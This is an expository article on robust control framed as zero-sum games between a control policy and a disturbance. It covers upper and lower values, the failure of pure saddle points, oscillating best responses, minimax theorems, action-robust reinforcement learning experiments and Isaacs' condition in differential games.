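# When pure saddle points fail to exist in control games between a policy and a disturbance

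## The two values of a control game and why alternating best responses need not settle

Robust control is the part of control engineering that deals with machines operating under adverse conditions, such as a gust of wind, a worn motor or a load heavier than the designer planned for. One way to design for these conditions is to treat them as an opponent in a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain. The control policy issues the machine's commands to keep a cost low, while the opponent chooses the forces, the noise or the machine's physical parameters to make that cost high. The designer would like to find an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Some control games have an equilibrium, but in others whichever player chooses second has an advantage, so no equilibrium exists and a procedure that improves each player's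 policy in turn keeps cycling.

In one example of a control game, a robot has to stay on its feet while an adversary pushes it. The robot's state at time t, xₜ, consists of its joint angles and speeds. The control policy π maps this state to a command, uₜ = π(xₜ), and the adversary's policy δ maps the same state to a push, wₜ = δ(xₜ). The physics then determines the next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ). Each step adds a running cost, such as the square of the robot's tilt plus a penalty for effort, and J(π, δ) is the total over the run, or the expected total if the physics is noisy. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), both players are learning agents that observe the same state at every step, act simultaneously and receive opposite rewards. The negative of the first player's reward is then a cost.

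The protagonist chooses π, and the disturbance chooses δ. Each player chooses from a set of policies called its policy class, such as linear gains or neural networks of one architecture. A pure policy is one fixed member of that class. Because J depends only on the two policies, the game has just two moves, however long the run lasts. Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley (1949), in *Games with Continuous, Convex Pay-off*, describe this as the "normal form" of a game, in which each player picks a complete strategy and the pay-off function determines the result.

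### Upper value, lower value and saddle point

Suppose the protagonist commits first and the disturbance replies with full knowledge of π. A careful protagonist picks the policy whose worst case is least bad, and the cost it can guarantee is the upper value, or min-max:

V⁺ = inf over π of [ sup over δ of J(π, δ) ].

If the disturbance commits first and the protagonist replies, the cost that the disturbance can guarantee is the lower value, or max-min:

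V⁻ = sup over δ of [ inf over π of J(π, δ) ].

The definitions use infimum and supremum because a minimum or maximum may not exist, as Başar (2018) points out in *Introduction to the Theory of Games*. The gap is V⁺ − V⁻. "Replying" here means responding to the whole policy. In continuous time, a similar question arises about the commands at every instant, and Isaacs' condition resolves it.

The two values differ even in a small game where the robot sets a brace p between 0 and 1, the push has a strength d between 0 and 1, and the cost is the squared mismatch, J = (p − d)². The worst push against a brace p is whichever end of the interval is farther from p, so the worst-case cost is the larger of p² and (1 − p)². This is smallest at p = 1/2, which gives V⁺ = 1/4. If the push comes first, the robot can match it exactly, so V⁻ = 0. The gap of 1/4 is the extra worst-case cost to the robot of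 moving first.

The gap is never negative. Take any π₀ and any δ₀. Then

inf over π of J(π, δ₀) ≤ J(π₀, δ₀) ≤ sup over δ of J(π₀, δ).

Because the left end does not depend on π₀ and the right end does not depend on δ₀, we can choose δ₀ to maximize the left end and π₀ to minimize the right end, which gives V⁻ ≤ V⁺.

A pure saddle point is a pair (π\*, δ\*) from which neither player gains by changing alone:

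J(π\*, δ) ≤ J(π\*, δ\*) ≤ J(π, δ\*) for every π and every δ.

A saddle point (π\*, δ\*) exists exactly when V⁺ = V⁻, some policy attains the outer minimum, and some disturbance attains the outer maximum. Suppose (π\*, δ\*) is a saddle point. The worst case of π\* is J(π\*, δ\*), so V⁺ ≤ J(π\*, δ\*). The smallest value of J that any policy can achieve against δ\* is also J(π\*, δ\*), so V⁻ ≥ J(π\*, δ\*). Since V⁻ cannot exceed V⁺, all three are equal, and π\* and δ\* attain the outer optima. Conversely, suppose V⁺ = V⁻, the worst case of π\* is V⁺, and the smallest value of J against δ\* is V⁻. Then J(π\*, δ\*) lies between V⁻ and V⁺, so it equals both, and the two saddle inequalities follow.

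Control problems can violate the attainment condition. Suppose the protagonist chooses a feedback gain k ≥ 0 with no upper limit, the disturbance satisfies |d| ≤ 1, and the cost is d²/(1 + k). Both values are zero, but every gain leaves a positive cost when |d| = 1, and a higher gain always lowers it. The game therefore has no saddle point, even though its two values are equal. Compact policy sets (in finite dimensions, closed and bounded ones) remove this problem. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) shows that a semicontinuous pay-off attains its outer optima on compact sets, so inf-sup statements become min-max statements.

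Even a smooth game can lack a pure saddle point. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example J = sin(x + y), where the protagonist chooses the number x and the disturbance chooses y. At an equilibrium both partial derivatives must be zero, so J must be at its maximum or minimum. But the protagonist can lower J from its maximum by slightly changing x, and the disturbance can raise it from its minimum by slightly changing y, so there is no pure saddle point, not even a local one. Whoever moves second can choose their preferred extreme of J, which gives V⁺ = 1 and V⁻ = −1.

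### The swing bound

A best response is the policy that does best against a fixed opponent. The obvious way to look for an equilibrium is to alternate best responses. We fully optimise the disturbance against the current protagonist, then fully optimise the protagonist against the new disturbance, and repeat. A pair of policies that a round leaves unchanged is a saddle point. If the gap between the game's two values is positive, no such pair exists, and we can quantify how badly the procedure fails.

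Let πₜ be the protagonist's policy at the start of round t. The disturbance picks δₜ₊₁ to maximise the cost against it. The cost is now the worst case of πₜ, and no policy has a worst case below V⁺, so

J(πₜ, δₜ₊₁) = sup over δ of J(πₜ, δ) ≥ V⁺.

The protagonist answers with πₜ₊₁. The cost is now the best achievable against δₜ₊₁, and no disturbance can hold that above V⁻, so

J(πₜ₊₁, δₜ₊₁) = inf over π of J(π, δₜ₊₁) ≤ V⁻.

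Every protagonist update therefore lowers the cost by at least the gap, and every later disturbance update raises it by at least the gap. This holds however many rounds are played, and the argument does not need convexity or continuity.

In practice, optimisers find only approximate best responses. If each response achieves a cost within e of the best one, the cost is at least V⁺ − e after a disturbance update and at most V⁻ + e after a protagonist update, so it swings by at least V⁺ − V⁻ − 2e. Once e reaches half the gap V⁺ − V⁻, this bound no longer guarantees any swing, so a training run with a weak optimiser can show no oscillation even when the game has no saddle point.

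In the sine game the bound is exact, because the cost alternates between 1 and −1 and this swing of 2 equals the gap. In the bracing game the swing is 1, four times the gap. If the protagonist starts at p = 0.3, the worst push is d = 1, at a cost of 0.49. The protagonist then moves to p = 1, which lowers the cost to 0. The disturbance moves to d = 0, which raises the cost to 1, and the protagonist moves to p = 0. From there both keep switching between the ends of the interval. Starting at the best guaranteed brace, p = 1/2, does not prevent this. Both extreme pushes then give a cost of 1/4, the disturbance picks one, and the protagonist moves to match it and never returns to 1/2.

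A positive gap forces alternating best responses to oscillate, but they can also oscillate when the gap is zero. Suppose the cost is J = pd, where the policy p and the disturbance d each lie between −1 and 1. The pair (0, 0) is a saddle point, so the gap is zero. Yet from any starting p other than 0, the best responses soon jump between −1 and 1, and the cost swings by 2.

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same thing happens in a less artificial game. The protagonist is a linear classifier with a hinge loss and a quadratic penalty on its weights. The disturbance may shift every input feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if its average value in each class lies within ε of zero, so that the disturbance can change the sign of that average. When the classifier puts a positive weight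 on such a feature, the worst shift changes the sign in both classes. The feature then points to the wrong class, so a classifier fitted to the shifted data gives it a zero or negative weight. If the weight turns negative, the shift reverses in the next round.

Balcan and colleagues study data with one robust feature and many weak non-robust ones. They show that the weights never converge if ε is more than twice the weak features' averages and both the number of weak features and the penalty are large enough. The game still has a pure equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives the non-robust features no weight.

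The costs logged during such a run can still give an upper bound on the gap. With exact responses, every cost recorded after a disturbance update is at least V⁺, and every cost recorded after a protagonist update is at most V⁻. The gap is therefore at most the lowest cost recorded after a disturbance update minus the highest cost recorded after a protagonist update. In the bracing game started at 0.3, this bound is 0.49 − 0 = 0.49, about twice the true gap of 0.25.

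### What the chase looks like

In a finite game, alternating best responses end in a cycle. Suppose the protagonist has m policies, the disturbance has n, and a fixed rule breaks ties. The protagonist's current policy then determines all later play. One of its policies must recur within m + 1 rounds, and the sequence repeats from there. If the gap is positive, the cycle contains at least two policies of each player, since a player that kept the same policy would leave the cost unchanged. The cycle lasts at most min(m, n) rounds.

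With a continuum of policies, alternating best responses need not repeat. Suppose the robot chooses its heading, the disturbance chooses the direction of its push, and the cost depends only on how far the push is ahead of the heading. The cost is 0 when the two directions match, rises linearly to 1 when the push is one radian ahead, and falls linearly back to 0 over the rest of the circle. The disturbance's best response is to push one radian ahead of the heading, and the robot's is to face the push. Both directions therefore advance by one radian per round. A full turn is an irrational number of radians, so neither player ever repeats a direction, even though the cost keeps alternating between 1 and 0.

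When J is continuous and the policy sets are compact, alternating best responses cannot converge. Suppose the policies approached a limit pair, which would lie inside the policy classes by compactness. By continuity, the costs just before and just after a protagonist update would both approach J at that pair. This is impossible because the two costs always differ by at least the gap. If the cost changes by at most L per unit of distance in the protagonist's parameters, each protagonist update must move those parameters by at least the gap divided by L.

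### Minimax theorems and the convexity rule

A player can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure policies. The player draws one policy from it before play and keeps that policy for the whole run. J then stands for the expected cost. If the upper and lower values agree when both players may mix, their common value is the mixed value of the game.

John von Neumann proved the classical result in 1928. As Sion (1958) states it in *On General Minimax Theorems*, a bilinear function on two finite-dimensional simplexes has a saddle point. A simplex here is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, and "bilinear" means linear in each player's probabilities separately. An expected cost is always bilinear, so every game with finitely many pure policies has a mixed value. Kindler and Trost (1989), in *Minimax Theorems for Interval Spaces*,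 credit the 1928 paper with a wider theorem, which covers any continuous function on simplexes that is quasi-convex in one player's choice and quasi-concave in the other's.

Sion's own theorem does without the simplexes. In the form given in *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) it asks for these conditions:

- Both policy sets are convex subsets of linear topological spaces (ordinary finite-dimensional space qualifies), and at least one of them is compact.
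- For each fixed δ, the cost is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in π. Quasi-convex means that the policies with a cost below any given level form a convex set. Lower semicontinuous means that the cost at a limit is never higher than the costs that lead up to it.
- For each fixed π, the cost is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in δ, which are the mirror images.

Then V⁺ = V⁻. The bracing game violates only the quasi-concavity condition. Against a brace of 1/2, a push of 1/2, halfway between the two extreme pushes, does less harm than either extreme.

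Letting both players randomize over their policies resolves most such failures. Irving Glicksberg's 1952 theorem, which Jin and colleagues restate, shows that every game with continuous J and compact policy sets in finite dimensions has a value in mixed strategies, even without convexity. But some discontinuous games on the unit square have no value even in mixed strategies. Work on robot learning often uses a finite version of the theorem. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), for example, assumes finite state and action spaces to establish its equilibrium, but a robot with continuous torques does not meet that assumption.

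The mixed value, where it exists, lies between V⁻ and V⁺, because a player that may mix can still play a pure policy. In the sine game it is 0, strictly between the two, because either player can make the expected cost 0 by drawing its angle uniformly from the full circle, whatever the other does. When the cost is convex in one player's choice, the mixed value equals V⁻ or V⁺.

Let the protagonist's policy set be convex and compact, and let J be continuous and convex in π for every δ. The protagonist then gains nothing by mixing, because convexity ensures that the average policy costs no more than the mixture's expected cost against every δ. If the disturbance mixes, the expected cost is still convex in π, since an average of convex functions is convex, and it is linear in the disturbance's probabilities. Sion's theorem therefore applies, and the upper and lower values of this enlarged game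 agree. The upper value is still V⁺, because for a fixed π the average cost over disturbances cannot exceed the worst-case cost. So the mixed value equals V⁺, and only the disturbance needs to randomise.

Bohnenblust and colleagues proved this in 1949 for an arbitrary set of disturbances. They also showed that if the protagonist's set has dimension n, the disturbance needs to mix at most n + 1 pure policies, and that n − k + 1 are enough if the min-max policies form a set of dimension k. For an arbitrary set of disturbances, such a mixture can come as close to the value as one likes but may not reach it. Compactness and continuity on the disturbance's side let the mixture reach it exactly. The bound of n + 1 arises because, at a min-max policy in the interior of the protagonist's set, the weighted average of the cost slopes under the policies being mixed must be zero, and in n dimensions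 n + 1 slopes suffice for that.

In the bracing game, the disturbance needs to randomize over only two pushes. If it chooses d = 0 and d = 1 with equal probability, the expected cost is p²/2 + (1 − p)²/2, which is never below 1/4. The probabilities become unequal when the cost is asymmetric. For example, let u = p − d and let the cost be exp(u) − u − 1, so that too much bracing hurts more than too little. The procedure of Bohnenblust and colleagues then gives a best brace of about 0.459 and a value of about 0.123, and the disturbance pushes at full strength with probability 0.582 and not at all with probability 0.418.

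Likewise, if the disturbance's set is convex and compact and J is continuous and concave in δ for every π, the mixed value equals V⁻ and only the protagonist needs to randomise. The entry *Convex game* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the version for the unit square, where the player with the concave pay-off plays a pure strategy and the opponent mixes at most two points. If the roles in the bracing game are reversed, so that the robot wants to be far from d, the cost −(p − d)² is concave in d. The robot's best pure policy then guarantees a cost of only 0, while a coin toss between the two ends guarantees an expected cost of −1/4, which is V⁻.

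Whether a designer gains by randomising depends on the shape of the cost. Başar remarks that the minimiser in a zero-sum game without a pure saddle point can lower her guaranteed expected cost by mixing. This is true when the cost is concave in the disturbance's choice, where mixing closes the entire gap between the two values, but false when the cost is convex in the minimiser's choice, where mixing gains nothing. Convexity also depends on which variable the player chooses. A cost can be convex in the force a motor applies but not in the feedback gain that produces the force, so changing the policy class can move a game from one case to the other.

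### The min-max policy without a saddle point

A policy that attains V⁺ is still sensible to build when no saddle point exists. Jin and colleagues show that such a policy always exists if J is continuous and both policy sets are compact, because the worst-case cost, as a function of π alone, then attains its minimum. They argue that adversarial training is a sequential game, in which one player commits to a classifier and the other then chooses the noise. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) takes the same view of most uses of min-max problems in machine learning. This view fits control at least as well, since an engineer installs a controller before the weather acts on it. The brace at 1/2 guarantees a cost of at most 1/4 against every allowed push, while the braces at 0 and 1, between which the alternating procedure jumps, each have a worst-case cost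 of 1.

Jin and colleagues note that finding the policy is NP-hard in general, and that a min-max point need not be a point where the slopes vanish. In the bracing game, for example, the cost at p = 1/2 and d = 1 still falls as p rises, but the protagonist stays at p = 1/2 because raising p would increase the cost under the opposite push. The alternating procedure does work, up to local optima, if the disturbance still responds fully but the protagonist takes one small gradient step instead of moving all the way to its best response. Jin and colleagues prove that this descends on the worst-case cost and approaches points where that cost is nearly stationary. Balcan and colleagues avoid alternating altogether in their classification game, where a formula gives the worst shift for any weights. They put the formula into the loss and minimise over the weights alone, which gives the robust classifier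 that alternating best responses fail to reach.

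## An adversary that shares the actuator: a one-step game with a gap

In the bracing game, the robot and the disturbance controlled separate variables. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) study a disturbance that acts through the robot's own motors. In each state, the protagonist's policy picks an action a and the disturbance's policy picks an action b from the same set. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how much influence the disturbance has.

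In the noisy-action model, the motors execute the blend (1 − α)a + αb. In the probabilistic model, they execute a with probability 1 − α and b with probability α. Tessler and colleagues associate the first with a constant interfering force, such as the extra weight of a robot heavier than expected, and the second with abrupt events, such as a sudden push. The average executed action is the same in both models, but the probabilistic model has a pure saddle point under mild conditions, while the noisy-action model can have a gap even in a game with one state and one step.

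### The squared-action game

The example that proves this has a and b in [−1, 1] and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. With cost defined as 1 minus reward, the noisy-action game is

J(a, b) = 1 − ((1 − α)a + αb)².

Full thrust in either direction costs 0, and no thrust costs 1. Let α = 0.1, so that the motors execute 0.9a + 0.1b.

If the protagonist commits first, the disturbance pushes the executed action towards zero by at most 0.1. The protagonist should therefore choose an action as far from zero as possible, a = 1 or a = −1. The disturbance replies with the opposite extreme, and the motors execute 0.8 or −0.8. The cost is then 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, which is the upper value of the game.

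If the disturbance commits first, any nonzero push helps the protagonist, which can apply full thrust in the same direction, so the disturbance does best with b = 0. The motors then execute 0.9 or −0.9, at a cost of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. This is the lower value, and the gap between it and the upper value is 0.17.

For any α up to 1/2, the same reasoning gives V⁺ = 1 − (1 − 2α)² and V⁻ = 1 − (1 − α)², so the gap is 2α − 3α². It is largest at α = 1/3, where it equals 1/3. Above α = 1/2 the disturbance can cancel any thrust completely. The upper value then stays at 1, and the gap, now (1 − α)², shrinks to zero as the disturbance takes over the motors. For the five values of α that Tessler and colleagues later used in their robot experiments, the squared-action game has these values:

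| α | Upper value | Lower value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0396 | 0.0199 | 0.0197 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.0975 | 0.0925 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.2775 | 0.2325 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

When the disturbance is weak (small α), the gap is small in absolute terms, but the upper value, which is the lowest cost a pure policy can guarantee, is still about twice the lower value.

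### The chase, and why small steps can hide it

Start alternating best responses at a = 1, with α = 0.1:

1. The disturbance moves to b = −1. The motors execute 0.8, and the cost is 0.36.
2. The protagonist moves to a = −1. The motors execute −1, and the cost falls to 0.
3. The disturbance moves to b = 1. The motors execute −0.8, and the cost returns to 0.36.
4. The protagonist moves to a = 1. The motors execute 1, and the cost is 0 again.

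The next disturbance move is b = −1, as in step 1, so the cycle repeats. The cost swings by 0.36, a little over twice the gap. It equals the upper value after each disturbance move. It then drops well below the lower value when the protagonist moves, because the protagonist can exploit the extreme push the disturbance has just committed to.

Other starting points lead to the same cycle. From a = 0.05, for example, the disturbance cancels the thrust with b = −0.45, the protagonist responds with a = −1, and the cycle continues from step 3. Starting the disturbance at b = 0, its best first move, also leads to this cycle.

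Players that take only small gradient steps behave differently, because they can stay at a = 1 and b = −1. Reducing a slightly from there raises the cost, and the protagonist gains only by jumping below a = −7/9. The disturbance is already playing its best reply, so the pair is a local saddle point, which the sine game of the previous section does not have.

Suppose both players follow their gradients with equal small step sizes, and the executed action starts positive. The protagonist then raises a, the disturbance lowers b one ninth as fast, and the executed action grows until the players reach a = 1 and b = −1. If the executed action starts negative, they reach a = −1 and b = 1. In both cases the cost settles at 0.36 without oscillating, even though the game has no pure saddle point.

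### What a coin toss buys

Suppose the protagonist plays a = 1 or a = −1 with equal odds, and the disturbance cannot see the result before choosing b. Expanding the square gives

J(a, b) = 1 − 0.81a² − 0.18ab − 0.01b².

The disturbance raises the cost through the cross term, −0.18ab, by choosing b with the opposite sign to a. Under the coin toss, a is zero on average, so this term vanishes and the expected cost is 0.19 − 0.01b². The disturbance's best reply is therefore b = 0, which gives a cost of 0.19. Against b = 0, the protagonist's cost is 1 − 0.81a², which is at least 0.19 for every a. The coin toss and b = 0 are therefore an equilibrium, and the mixed value is 0.19.

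The cost is concave in b, so only the protagonist needs to randomise to close the whole gap. Tessler and colleagues give the same argument in terms of reward, but they misprint the expected squared action as (1 − α)² + α²b, where the last term should be α²b². The printed formula would make b = −1 the adversary's best reply and give an expected reward of 0.80, but they correctly state the result as (1 − α)², which is 0.81.

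The odds do not have to be exactly equal. If the protagonist chooses a = 1 with probability 0.6, the disturbance replies with b = −1 and the expected cost is 0.216, much closer to 0.19 than to the 0.36 that a pure policy guarantees. Keeping the result of the coin flip secret matters more, because a disturbance that sees it will oppose the chosen thrust and bring the cost back to 0.36.

Alternating best responses never find the coin toss, but double oracle, a method that keeps past policies and mixes over them, does.

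### Why the probabilistic model has no gap

Now use the same reward in the probabilistic model. The motors execute a nine times out of ten and b one time out of ten, so the expected cost is

0.9(1 − a²) + 0.1(1 − b²).

This formula has no cross term. The protagonist's best choice is full thrust whatever b is, and the disturbance's best choice is no thrust whatever a is. The pairs (a = 1, b = 0) and (a = −1, b = 0) are both pure saddle points with a cost of 0.1. Alternating best responses reach one of these pairs within a round and stay there.

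The same separation works in games with many states and steps. Let Q(s, x) be the expected total cost of executing the action x in state s now, when both players play optimally afterwards. A discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later costs. The value of the probabilistic game in state s is then

V(s) = (1 − α) min over a of Q(s, a) + α max over b of Q(s, b).

The two players still affect each other over time, because the disturbance's actions help determine which states the protagonist will face. But within a single state, neither player's best action depends on what the other does there, so the order of moves doesn't matter and neither player needs to randomise. In the noisy-action model, by contrast, a and b both enter one term, Q(s, (1 − α)a + αb), which generally can't be split into a function of a plus a function of b.

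Tessler and colleagues prove that a deterministic saddle point exists in the probabilistic model when there are finitely many states, the action set is compact, and the rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the action. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a different proof, working backwards from the last step, for games with finitely many states, actions and steps.

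The separation also gives an algorithm that provably converges. Tessler and colleagues' algorithm alternates between finding the protagonist's optimal policy against the current disturbance and improving the disturbance. The improved disturbance chooses, in each state, the action with the highest immediate cost plus expected future cost under the current pair of policies. In a softer version, the disturbance's new policy mixes the improved policy, with weight η, and the old one, with weight 1 − η. Each iteration multiplies the largest error in the value, over all states, by at most 1 − η + γη.

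With γ = 0.99 and a full update (η = 1), this factor is 0.99, so the error at least halves within 69 iterations. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.999 and the bound rises to about 700 iterations. The proof also holds with the roles exchanged, so that the disturbance fully optimises and the protagonist looks one step ahead. It does not cover the procedure in which both players fully optimise in turn.

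A similar method would converge for the noisy-action model, but its second stage is harder because it has to solve a one-step min-max problem over randomised actions in every state. Neither ordinary single-player optimisation nor a single gradient calculation can do that in general. In the squared-action game, the coin toss is the solution to this one-step problem.

Liu and colleagues point out that the original algorithm also needs an exact solver for the first stage, which makes it unsuitable when the rewards or the dynamics are unknown. Their algorithm learns from simulated episodes in which the disturbance's action replaces the policy's with probability α. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the value, and their difference is an upper bound on how far the current policy is from optimal. For small target errors, the number of episodes it needs grows with the numbers of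 states, actions and steps at the best rate possible without a disturbance, up to logarithmic factors. The general game-solving algorithms they compare it with need more episodes, by a factor of either the number of actions or the square of the number of steps.

### The 2019 robot experiments

Tessler and colleagues also trained neural networks on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine. They adapted DDPG, a 2015 learning algorithm in which one network, the actor, maps each state to a single action and another, the critic, estimates how good that action is. To choose the disturbance, they added a third network that also maps each state to a single action. They alternated N gradient steps for the actor with one for the disturbance network.

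They tuned the method on Hopper, a one-legged robot, using the five values of α in the table above, N = 2, 5, 10 and 20, and three exploration noise settings, including no noise. They trained each configuration from five random seeds and tested the final policy for 100 episodes, without the disturbance player and with robot masses outside the training set.

The probabilistic model's performance varied predictably with α, peaking between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy-action model often did about as well, but its performance showed no clear pattern and could change radically with slight changes in the settings. Tessler and colleagues chose α = 0.1 for both models, with ten actor steps per disturbance step for the probabilistic model and one for the noisy-action model.

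With these settings, both models outperformed ordinary DDPG on most of the other simulated robots, even when nothing disturbed the robot. On the inverted pendulum, however, the probabilistic model did worse than DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit every task, or that the disturbance was too strong for the actor to learn to balance the pole.

The experiments cannot show that the noisy-action model's erratic results come from its missing saddle point. Both players used deterministic networks in both models. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that searching only deterministic policies is suboptimal in the noisy-action model, and that with neural networks their method is a heuristic for either model. They never compared a deterministic protagonist with a randomising one, which would reveal the gap. The test runs could not reveal it either, because they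 had no disturbance player. In the squared-action game without a disturbance, a = 1, a = −1 and the coin toss all have the same cost.

Tessler and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they swapped the ratio of actor to disturbance updates. With many actor steps per disturbance step, the protagonist in effect replies to a slow-moving disturbance, which corresponds to the lower value; reversing the ratio makes the disturbance reply, which corresponds to the upper value. They expected the swap to hurt the noisy-action model and leave the probabilistic one unchanged, but they report that the stronger disturbance degraded performance, contrary to the theory. They suggest that the actor received fewer updates because the total number of steps was fixed, and that a faster disturbance may have driven the actor to a poor solution sooner.

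The squared-action game shows how the second explanation could work without involving the gap. If the disturbance fully optimises after every small protagonist step, it cancels any a between −1/9 and 1/9. The executed action is then zero, where the cost has zero slope, so a protagonist that starts in this range stays there at a cost of 1, far above the upper value of 0.36.

The same game suggests that the swap is a poor test for a gap. A protagonist that starts at a = 1 and takes small gradient steps stays there under either ratio, while the disturbance moves to b = −1. The cost ends at 0.36 in both cases, although the two values differ by 0.17.

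Another experiment suggests causes that have little to do with equilibrium. Tessler and colleagues collected training data without the disturbance's interference but still used the disturbance when updating the networks. The noisy-action model kept most of its advantage, so its training objective seems to help by itself, perhaps as a form of regularisation. The probabilistic model lost its advantage, so it needed the interference as well. With no added exploration noise, it had also beaten DDPG on Hopper, which suggests that the disturbance's interruptions provided some of the exploration.

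### What later work does about the adversary

One response has been to look for mixed strategies. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses the noisy-action model with α = 0.1 and adds random noise to both players' gradient steps to sample from a mixed equilibrium. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) uses the same kind of gradient noise with the noisy-action model for drones. But the algorithm printed in the 2020 paper returns a single set of weights for a deterministic policy. In the squared-action game, any such policy has a worst-case cost of at least 0.36, however it was trained.

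In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) avoid training an adversary, which they argue needs extra samples and can be harder than the original task. In their model, the disturbance changes each component of the action by at most ε. A critic learns to estimate the cost of an action, assuming the worst perturbation at every later step. The algorithm searches for that perturbation by taking 15 to 20 gradient steps on the critic, then improves the policy using a weighted combination of the normal and worst-case estimates. The policy commits to an action before the disturbance responds, so the worst-case part of the objective targets the upper value.

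Nie and colleagues compare this with training alongside an adversary in the two 2019 models, and report the better of the two models for each test. They measure return, which is cost with the sign reversed, so higher is better. On Ant, a four-legged robot, their method averages 6,228 without any attack, ordinary training 5,548, and adversary training 705. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, under the strongest attack, their method averages 1,172 and adversary training 1,070, a difference well within the reported errors. Adversary training's low score on Ant may be partly due to how they implemented or tuned it, since Tessler and colleagues found that both models improved on their baseline in most tasks. The new method also takes longer to train for the same number of steps, at 5.41 hours instead of 1.87 on Walker2d.

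Computing the worst perturbation afresh for each policy stops the policy and the perturbation from chasing each other, but the gap remains and affects the convergence proof. Between two lines of the proof, Nie and colleagues switch without comment from the policy choosing first to the perturbation choosing first. In the squared-action game with their additive perturbation and ε = 0.2, the cost is 0.36 when the policy chooses first and 0 when the perturbation does. For deterministic policies, keeping the policy first throughout repairs this step, and the method then doesn't need a saddle point.

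## Isaacs' condition in continuous time

The bracing game and the squared-action game end after each player has made one choice. A real robot keeps issuing commands while the disturbance keeps pushing, and a differential game describes this contest in continuous time. The state x(t) moves according to

dx/dt = f(x, u, v),

where the protagonist chooses the control u(t) and the disturbance chooses v(t), each from its own set of allowed controls. The run ends at a fixed time T, and the cost is g(x(T)), a function of the final state. Games with a running cost also fit this form, because an extra state variable can accumulate that cost until the end, as Platzer (2015), in *Differential Hybrid Games*, notes.

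Rufus Isaacs coined the term "differential game" in the early 1950s while studying pursuit problems. According to Bernhard's *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (2015), most people ignored this work until Isaacs published his book in 1965. The condition named after him concerns whether, at a single instant of play, it matters which player picks its control first.

### One short time step

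A player who knows the opponent's policy can work out the opponent's command at every instant. Committing to a policy first is therefore, in effect, moving first at every instant.

Let V⁺(t, x) be the upper value of the game that starts at time t in state x, and divide time into steps of length h. In each step the protagonist commits to u, the disturbance sees u and picks v, and the state moves to about x + h f(x, u, v). The rest of the game then has the upper value of the new state, so

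V⁺(t, x) ≈ min over u of max over v of V⁺(t + h, x + h f(x, u, v)).

If V⁺ is smooth, we can expand the right-hand side to first order in h. Let p be the gradient of V⁺ with respect to x. The terms V⁺(t, x) cancel, and dividing by h and letting it shrink to zero gives

∂V⁺/∂t + min over u of max over v of p·f(x, u, v) = 0, with V⁺(T, x) = g(x).

The expression p·f(x, u, v) is the Hamiltonian, the rate at which the motion changes the value. If the game has a running cost L(x, u, v) that we keep separate, the Hamiltonian is L + p·f. When the disturbance moves first in each step, the same derivation gives an equation for the lower value V⁻, with max-min in place of min-max. Write H⁺(x, p) for the min-max of the Hamiltonian and H⁻(x, p) for its max-min. The upper and lower Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equations are then

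∂V⁺/∂t + H⁺(x, ∇V⁺) = 0 and ∂V⁻/∂t + H⁻(x, ∇V⁻) = 0.

H⁺ is never below H⁻, for the same reason that V⁺ is never below V⁻. Where they differ, moving second in one step is worth about h(H⁺ − H⁻). The run contains T/h steps, so the total advantage does not shrink as the steps get shorter. Isaacs' condition requires H⁺ = H⁻ at every time, state and gradient p, which makes the two equations identical.

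This derivation is informal because it assumes a smooth value, and many value functions have kinks. The modern theory uses viscosity solutions, which need no gradient at a kink. At each point, the left-hand side of the equation must be at least zero when the gradient is replaced by the slopes of any plane that touches the graph from above, and at most zero when it is replaced by the slopes of any plane that touches from below. *Differential games with asymmetric and correlated information* (2014) recalls that in standard differential games each of the two values is the unique viscosity solution of its own equation.

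### Non-anticipative strategies and the names of the values

In continuous time, a non-anticipative strategy lets one player see the other's current command, as the step-by-step argument does. For the protagonist, it is a rule α that turns the disturbance's signal v into a control signal u = α[v]. If two disturbance signals agree up to time s, the protagonist's responses to them must also agree up to s. The rule therefore cannot use the disturbance's future commands, but it can use the current one, which Platzer calls a "slight edge".

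The player with that edge is the one who moves second. The lower value is therefore

V⁻ = inf over α of [ sup over v of J(α[v], v) ],

even though it is written as an inf-sup. The upper value gives the reacting strategy β to the disturbance:

V⁺ = sup over β of [ inf over u of J(u, β[u]) ].

Platzer uses these definitions, and a reader used to ordinary games could easily swap the two names. Other authors follow the usual convention. In *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix, 2011), the sup-inf is the lower value and the inf-sup is the upper value, but the first player maximises. In *Zero-sum and nonzero-sum differential games without Isaacs condition* (Li and Li, 2015), the first player minimises, and the upper value is again an inf-sup. A safe way to compare papers is to check which player can react to the other's latest command.

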